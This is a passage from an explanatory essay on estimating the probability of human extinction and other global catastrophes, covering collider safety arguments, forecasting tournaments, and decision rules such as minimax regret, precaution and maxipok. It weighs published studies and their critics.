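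Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of humanity's survival more carefully, to set a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. In effect, they put a number on part of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 87,000, the species would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. At 1 in 14,000, it would have had a one-in-a-million chance. They conclude that the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the first limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

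Observation selection could make this record misleading, but how much depends on whether science can arise early. If a species always needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would find at least 200,000 years of survival behind them, however dangerous their world was. If science can also arise early, by luck, scientists on very dangerous worlds will usually have short histories, because most species that take a long time to develop science die out first. For example, if extinctions happened once in 1,000 years on average and the breakthrough normally took a million years, a typical surviving scientist would look back on about 1,000 years. So if science can arise early, a record of 200,000 years is still evidence of a safe world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if the breakthrough had a constant chance of happening, observation selection would raise their limits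 by less than a factor of two.

The bias is much larger if early science was almost impossible, but they find that implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also fit the fossil record, which shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

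Seth Baum, an American researcher who studies global catastrophes, objects that deep history is weak evidence about modern civilisation. Stone Age people did not depend on harvests, power grids or world trade, so an eruption that they survived could still bring down modern societies. The objection is strongest for collapse. Farming societies have existed for about 10,000 years, and even if no natural disaster in that time could have ended farming, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as 1 in 3,300 a year, or about 3% a century. For industrial societies, with about 250 years of history, it would allow over 1% a year. For extinction, the longer record still seems the better guide, because eight billion people spread over every continent are harder to wipe out than a few scattered bands.

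Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this. Their limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI. They note that even some natural dangers may have grown, because air travel could spread a disease further and a government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. They think the man-made risks are probably larger than the natural ones, and illustrate this with Kennedy's odds. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. Both Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are guesses, whereas the limit is based on fossil evidence.

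### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists can sometimes calculate the chance of an unprecedented event from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should trust the result when it is extremely small. Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. That is the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The catastrophe, X, could also happen because the argument, A, is flawed. Adding the two possibilities gives:

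P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expression P(X | A) means the probability of X given A, and it is the only term that the report supplies. Say the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For ordinary risks the correction is trivial. If the report had estimated a 10% chance, allowing for the same possibility of a mistake would hardly change the estimate.

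Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. They also use hospital drug doses as a test of simple arithmetic under pressure, and find that staff get about 1–2% wrong.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in a risk estimate into errors of calculation, model and theory. A calculation error destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 is an example of a model error. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Lord Kelvin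 made an error of theory when he used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

A risk estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so it matters little that a flaw in the reasoning behind it could also mean the true risk is lower. That objection would work for an estimate of 50%. A more serious one is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. Their own argument may be wrong too, but even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

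The hardest term to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million cuts the total from one in a million to two in a billion, close to the report's original figure. The formula shows that a tiny calculated probability is not the final answer, but its replacement still depends on a guess. A better remedy is a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in a million chance that both are, which also brings the total down to about two in a billion.

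### Two safety reports on colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One analysis used this argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

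The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival proves little, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument by considering when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their new limit was below one in a trillion a year. Correcting this flaw lowered the estimate, but nobody could have known that it would before the flaw was discovered.

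For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's remaining lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

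Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. They calculated that, with 6.5 billion people then alive, anyone who tolerated up to 1,000 expected deaths from the collider would have to believe the chance of disaster was below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and called for more analysis by people inside and outside physics.

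Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure can only be the probability if the physics is right. Declining to publish it was sensible, because the three separate arguments give a reader better grounds for confidence than such a small number would.

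### Asking people

No theory lets anyone calculate the probability of most man-made risks, so researchers ask people for their opinions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used that figure in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* but warned that it was probably unreliable, partly because nobody had trained or tested the participants.

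A skilled interviewer can get more from experts. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that it could happen. He asked what fundamental reason ruled it out, and what properties such a disease would need. By the end, all but one accepted that it was possible, and the exception was relying on public health services to stop any outbreak. None would let Manheim quote them, because they thought even discussing the subject could damage their reputations. The published estimates therefore come disproportionately from people who don't mind giving them.

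Forecasters usually improve by finding out whether they were right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains why ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly: the results come too slowly, and it is hard to find events that would show sooner which forecasters are on the right track. Betting doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. One proposal is to let people buy and sell places in survival shelters, since the price of a place would rise with the danger.

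### The persuasion tournament

The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people who had repeatedly predicted world events better than others. Superforecasters' advantage is well documented for events up to a year away, but it shrinks after that. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. Because forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked for decades, the organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

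The tournament counted the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, and a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results, and its readers' comments add some details from the full report. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
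|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The forecasters also disagreed with Ord about which dangers are worst. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord had rated engineered pandemics about thirty times more likely than nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, though that category includes more than extinction.

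Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of argument, despite the bonuses. Some participants blamed the format, in which dozens of mostly anonymous people exchanged written comments and often waited a week for an answer. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This suggests a general outlook, and not only knowledge of each hazard, influenced their estimates.

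The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out. A limitation of the superforecasters was that many were new to the subject.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. This is a more promising use of forecasters than asking for another estimate, because it at least identifies evidence that both sides would accept.

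### Scoring the forecasters

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

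The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, but the median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate.

The institute had hoped that the short-term scores would help it judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. The experts' better record on AI progress does not show that they were right about AI risk either, since someone can expect powerful systems soon and also expect people to control them. More questions will be resolved in 2030, but the results may not favor either the participants who were most worried about AI or those who were least worried, because the two groups largely agreed in their short-term forecasts in 2022.

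### How the question changes the answer

Some of these estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. People may treat 1% as the lowest sensible answer on a percentage scale, while a "1 in" format encourages them to compare the risk with lotteries. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less because they had more practice with probabilities, but said the size of the effect had surprised the team. Even a tenfold bias would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI.

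A larger and slightly newer survey also produced inconsistent answers. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked specifically about people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. A forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, points to another inconsistency. The researchers expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of human labour until 2116.

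### Should anyone publish the numbers?

With evidence this weak, it is reasonable to argue against publishing figures at all. People drop the caveats as they repeat a number. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Ord meant his estimate of one in six to show only the right order of magnitude, and he based it on personal judgements about many separate risks. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that researchers often cite estimates from poor applications of a method when more rigorous ones exist, and that policymakers and the media respond well to a famous person's opinion. Leveson's complaint about software, that a made-up probability is worse than none, applies here too.

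The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers cannot avoid choosing, and they have only rough expert judgements to work with.

Suppose a £10 billion programme would halve the chance of a pandemic that kills all eight billion people. At the British value of £1.65 million per death prevented, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of the pandemic is more than about 1.5 in a million. A government that refuses to pay is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has estimated it. Expected loss is only one possible decision rule, and this value of life was not designed for extinction. Even so, officials may need to know only whether the probability is above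 or below a threshold. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%, over sixty times the threshold here, so even the less worried group's estimate would justify the spending.

Other decisions depend on the part that is in dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that anyone could block any project by claiming that it has a tiny chance of ending the world. It replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. But those claims are opinions of the kind that the tournament collected, and some informed people give low figures. If a ban on advanced AI cost £100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and eliminated the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the same arithmetic would easily justify the ban if that risk were 20%, but not if it were 0.12%. A government would have to decide which of the two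 groups to believe, and their forecasting records do not yet give it a reason to prefer either.

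## How should one decide when the loss could be total?

A government that can't tell which forecasters to believe still has to act. In an example with invented numbers, it must either allow a new technology now or delay it. Delaying causes a loss of 1 unit and removes the danger completely. Proceeding causes no loss unless it leads to a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 10,000 units. Specialists put the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and no available evidence narrows the range.

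### One choice under several rules

The expected loss from proceeding is 10,000 multiplied by the probability. That equals the cost of delay at a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the government should proceed if the true probability is lower and delay if it is higher. The specialists' range includes probabilities above and below 1 in 10,000, so the government cannot use expected loss to decide.

Two other rules need only the lowest and highest probabilities in the range. Under the *worst-case rule*, the government compares the options at the least favourable probability. Under *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the government works out how much more each option could cost than the choice it would have made had it known the probability. This extra cost is the option's regret, and the government picks the option whose largest regret is smaller.

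| Option | Expected loss at 1 in 100,000 | Expected loss at 1 in 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.1 | 100 | 99 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both rules favour delay by a wide margin, but delay is very cheap in this example. As its cost rises, the rules change their verdicts at different points:

| Rule | Highest cost at which it favours delay |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, using the lowest probability | 0.1 |
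| Expected loss, giving each tenfold step in the range equal weight | About 14 |
| Minimax regret | About 50 |
| Worst-case rule, applied to expected loss | 100 |
| Worst-case rule, applied to the outcome itself | 10,000 |

If delay sacrifices less than 0.1 units, delay is the better choice under every rule, so the specialists' disagreement does not affect the decision. If the loss from delay is 30 units, the decision depends on which rule is used.

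Minimax regret and the worst-case rule depend heavily on the highest probability estimate, although they seem to avoid the argument about probabilities. If the most worried specialist lowered her estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the limit would fall from 50 to about 5 under minimax regret and from 100 to about 10 under the worst-case rule. If the least worried specialist lowered his from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, neither limit would change noticeably. A government that adopts either rule therefore gives most of the power to whoever decides which alarming estimates are credible.

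### Putting a price on extinction

The figure of 10,000 units also needs a basis. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative. That is about $100,000 for each person then alive, far below the values American regulators use for a life. Even at that figure, a one in 10 million yearly chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth would have an expected cost of $60 million a year.

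Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) counted future people as well. He considered a $20 billion asteroid defence that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century. If humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years, with ten billion people on Earth at any one time, the defence would save an expected eight billion years of life, at a cost of $2.50 per year. That low cost depends on counting the 1.6 million years. If we count only people alive today and give them 40 more years each, the same defence costs $125,000 per year of life, well above the $50,000 that American analysts often cite as a threshold for medical treatment.

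Discounting has a similar effect. At 3% a year, all the future years of a population that never dies out are together worth only about 33 times the present year. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that ordinary rates would make human survival seem unimportant. It finds large benefits from halving all risks of human origin over the next century, but they shrink as the discount rate rises.

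The risk of extinction is also a reason to discount future benefits. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year, there is only a 61% chance that anyone will be alive in fifty years to benefit from an investment made today. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) concludes that a greater risk of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to prevent it. The philosopher David Thorstad made a related argument in 2023. If the yearly chance of extinction is always h, humanity can expect to last about 1/h years, so removing the danger for a single year gains h × 1/h, or one year. The gain is the same whether h is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Protecting humanity this year is worth millions of years only if later generations will be much safer than we are, and Matheny's calculation depends on the assumption that they will be.

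### A case that needs only the living

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Mainly from Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% in the next decade. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion on precautions such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that this would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit cautiously:

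1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

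About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to assume a 0.5-point reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate. Under those assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The value of a statistical life works only for small changes in risk, and Shulman and Thornley stay within that limit because their programme changes each person's risk by only about 1 in 1,800. Their assumption that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is harder to defend. They restate it rather than support it when they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. On their cautious values, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points, so if the total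 risk over the decade were smaller than that, even a programme that eliminated it would fail the cost-benefit test.

Their second argument does not depend on unprecedented events. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost. This is the strongest part of their case, though it does not apply to AI or nuclear war.

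Shulman and Thornley also warn against basing policy on the value of future people. A government that did so could justify building sealed underground colonies, or paying scientists large salaries not to develop slightly risky technologies, but it would have to cut pensions and medical care to fund them, and voters would remove it. They criticise Matheny for including future generations in his calculation of the cost of saving a year of life, then judging the result by a threshold that governments use for people alive today. They would still let governments spend on refuges, but only as much as today's citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future.

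### The dismal theorem

Another problem with expected loss is that it can be infinite when losses have no upper limit. If a loss of 10 has a chance of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has a chance of 1 in 100, and so on for ever, each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the chances instead fell a hundredfold at each step, starting at 1 in 100, the total would be only about 0.11. A distribution has a *fat tail* when the chances of extreme losses fall so slowly that those losses dominate the average.

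The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that analysts who know too little about a catastrophe will end up with a fat tail even if the underlying variation is an ordinary bell curve. With limited data, they can't know exactly how wide the curve is, so they have to average over many possible widths, including very large ones. The averaged curve has a much fatter tail than any of the bell curves in it. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

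His *dismal theorem* combines this with the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich. Its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. Let p(k) be the probability that a catastrophe divides consumption by ten k times over. The value today of guaranteeing one extra unit to people in that uncertain future is then proportional to:

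p(0) + 100 p(1) + 10,000 p(2) + 1,000,000 p(3) + …

With a bell curve of known width, the probabilities eventually fall by more than a factor of 100 at each step, so the sum is finite. With a fat tail, doubling k might only divide the probability by 16, and the terms grow for ever. Society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one certain unit in the future. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

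- The spread of possible outcomes is uncertain, and neither data nor prior knowledge sets an upper limit on it.
- An extra unit becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing stops consumption from falling all the way to zero.

Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite amount. He considered adding a limit on how bad the catastrophe could be, but the answer then depends mainly on where the analyst sets the limit, and there is almost no evidence about where it should be.

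William Nordhaus (2010), who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. If aversion to risk is low enough or the tail thin enough, the expected loss is finite and cost-benefit analysis works as usual. The assumption about zero consumption also implies that a society would give up nearly everything to remove the slightest chance of total ruin, and no society behaves that way about asteroids. Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2011 that the value of an extra unit of consumption should have an upper limit. With such a limit, the expected loss is finite whatever the tail looks like, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. He added that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes for the same money, and society cannot spend most of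 its income on each.

These replies rebut the infinite result, but the main idea survives, and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. When outcomes are this uncertain, an analyst's assumptions about the far tail can matter more than everything anyone has measured. If only the living count, the loss from extinction is limited to eight billion deaths. The 10,000 units in the government's choice are a similar limit, without which the government could not calculate a break-even probability.

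### Precaution

Others would stop weighing costs against probabilities. The best-known statement of the *precautionary principle*, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is mild: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone disagrees with that, but it does not tell a government what to do, because the argument is usually about whether a measure is cost-effective. Stronger versions require anyone proposing a risky activity to prove that it is safe.

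Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power because of a possible accident may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people too. Sunstein argues that people who think the principle gives clear advice are looking at only some of the risks.

He did propose a form of precaution for catastrophic harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). At a minimum, regulators should consider the expected loss from an unlikely disaster, which people tend to ignore. They should also be willing to pay something extra for a margin of safety, as a householder does for insurance. They should consider avoiding the worst case only when they cannot assign probabilities at all, and even then they must take into account what the precaution costs and what new risks it creates. This approach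 supports delay by the government if delay costs 1 unit. If delay costs 60 units, the approach identifies what the government should consider but does not settle the choice.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, also writing in 2006, set out more exactly when avoiding the worst case is reasonable. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and have an alternative whose worst outcome is acceptable. A delay that loses 1 unit easily meets these conditions, but one that caused a famine would not.

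### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a strict precautionary principle but applies it to very few cases. The paper distinguishes harm that stays local from *ruin*, which spreads through the whole system and allows no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything cannot play the next round, however good the odds. Probability theorists call such a state an *absorbing barrier*.

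Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks tolerable once, but anyone who accepts it once could accept it again for the same reason. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also argue that because ruin lasts forever, its harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Under their rule the government should delay, whatever benefits it gives up by doing so.

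The repetition argument is a good reason to judge a policy of taking risks as a whole instead of each risk alone. It doesn't show that ruin is inevitable, because the risks may get smaller. If the first risk is 1 in 10,000 and each later one is half the one before, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000, even over infinitely many rounds. The argument from infinite loss can't rank the options when every option leaves some chance of extinction. Each option then has an infinite expected loss, whether that chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in a billion.

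Taleb and colleagues treat everyday and natural risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived trillions of small variations. They dismiss the objection that a cautious person could never cross the road. One pedestrian's death, they reply, does not spread to everyone else, and they think Sunstein's critique fails to distinguish such local harm from global ruin. They would therefore allow small-scale nuclear power, subject to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because its accidents are local. But they want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross with wild plants.

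Taleb and colleagues' case against genetically modified crops depends heavily on labeling the risk "systemic". Once a technology has that label, evidence hardly counts, since they compare a good safety record so far to surviving a round of Russian roulette. They call the risk of famine without modified crops a distraction and blame hunger on bad policy. A critic can fairly reply that a plant could spread across a continent without coming close to ending human life, and that somebody has to estimate the probability of extinction before banning the plant.

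The principle also gives no clear answer when both options threaten the whole system. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but temperatures would jump if a war stopped the spraying. Without spraying, the original warming remains. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing a source of danger to adding an intervention, so they would presumably cut emissions instead, which is sound advice if there is time.

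The government's choice shows the same difficulty. The worst-case rule favored delay only because delay removed the danger. If delay instead left the country exposed to a different catastrophe, equally costly and equally uncertain, its worst expected loss would be 101 units, against 100 for proceeding. The same rule would then favor proceeding.

### Plans that hold up in many futures

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the early 2000s, begins with the available plans instead of a forecast. It is meant for deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Analysts use a computer to test each plan in thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They change the plan to withstand those conditions and test it again. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a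 plan that does tolerably well in all the futures they expect.

Suppose the government's analysts add a third option, a staged release with independent tests, which costs 0.3 units and prevents 99% of catastrophes. Its expected loss is 0.3 units if the original chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 and 1.3 if it was 1 in 100. It is never more than 0.3 units worse than the best choice, so it is now the choice under minimax regret. Delay is still the choice under the worst-case rule, because its highest expected loss is 1 unit, compared with 1.3 for the staged release. The staged release has the lowest expected loss whenever the original chance is between about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 143. Specialists who cannot agree on one probability might still agree on whether it exceeds 1 in 143.

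The method depends on having a good third option, and when the loss could be total, the tests themselves must not be able to cause it. The thousands of futures also come from models that people built, so they leave out any danger that nobody imagined. Analysts still have to decide whether a plan that fails in 2% of the futures is robust enough. If they simply count futures, they implicitly give each one the same probability.

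### Measures of the tail

Banks face a milder form of the problem, and their risk measures can easily miss a rare disaster. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the loss a bank expects to exceed only 1% of the time. For the government's technology, it is zero whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100, because nothing goes wrong more than 99% of the time.

*Conditional value at risk*, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in that worst 1% of cases. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of those cases have a loss of 10,000 units and the rest have none, so the average is 10 units, ten times the loss from delay. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average is 10,000. By this measure, delay is the better choice across the whole range of the specialists' estimates, and would be for any chance above 1 in a million. International banking regulators replaced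 value at risk with this measure, at the 97.5% level, in their 2016 rules for trading losses.

This is a clear way to express extra concern about disasters, but the chosen level determines how strong that concern is. For a rare enough catastrophe, averaging over the worst 1% multiplies the expected loss by 100, and averaging over the worst 5% multiplies it by 20. No theory establishes which level is right for extinction. The measure also requires a probability, and if the tail is fat enough, both it and the ordinary average are infinite.

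### Whose loss?

Bostrom's rule for existential risks, which he calls *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not rely on averages. It also differs from the worst-case rule, which he thinks would lead to absurd choices. Since no action can rule out extinction completely, every option has the same worst outcome. People who cared only about that outcome might as well enjoy themselves, whereas maxipok at least favours making extinction less likely.

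Taken literally, Bostrom's rule would require the government to accept any loss short of an existential catastrophe in return for the smallest improvement in the odds of avoiding one. He offers it only as a rule of thumb and accepts that other things matter too. He bases it on the number of people who could live in the future. If Earth could sustain a population of a billion for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ more lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

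In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that this kind of analysis hides contested values behind numbers and abstract definitions. They say the dominant approach to existential risk assumes that more happy lives are always better and that humanity ought to become technologically advanced. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one destroyed by nuclear war. They suspect most people would not put these two outcomes in the same category. Toby Ord's definition refers only to humanity's "potential", but they reply that nobody can identify threats to that potential without first deciding what it is.

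The government's choice shows that the charge is serious. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, so that each unit stands for 800,000 lives. If an official counts only Britain's 70 million people, the loss falls to less than 90 units and the break-even probability rises above 1 in 100, so she should proceed whichever specialist is right. If a colleague with the same evidence about the technology adds a trillion future people, the loss rises to more than 1.2 million units, so he should delay whichever specialist is right.

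Cremer and Kemp also object to using expected value where the probabilities are little more than guesses. They cite *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a vast number of happy days in exchange for a wallet. If the number is large enough, it outweighs any doubt about the wizard, and expected value favours handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility. That would rule out the wizard's offer, but many hazards could each fall below the threshold and still add up to a serious danger, as they can in the bottom band of a risk register.

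Finally, they worry about what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. The nuclear threat led the United States to give one person the power to launch its weapons and to build a large system of official secrecy. They fear that Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions could serve future autocrats in the same way. A decision rule should therefore also count the dangers of the response. They propose studying the risks separately from the ethics, stating all assumptions openly, and putting proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

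Part of Cremer and Kemp's criticism does not apply to Shulman and Thornley, whose argument doesn't rely on future people or space colonies. Both pairs also agree that a policy most citizens would reject is a bad one. But cost-benefit analysis still involves value judgments, since Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only American deaths. Cremer and Kemp's assemblies would involve them too. Citizens would still need somebody's estimate of the danger, and foreigners and the unborn would have no vote unless the organisers found a way to represent them. The assemblies' advantage is that the people choosing whom to count would have to do so in public.

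### Refusing to trade

Hanger-Kopp and Handmer, in *The need for a new narrative*, claim that existential risks "cannot, by definition, be traded off against other objectives". They argue that any such trade implies that people are prepared to accept the possibility of extinction. They doubt that methods invented for house fires and shipping losses suit such threats, and would rely more on precaution, fixed limits and qualitative methods such as storytelling.

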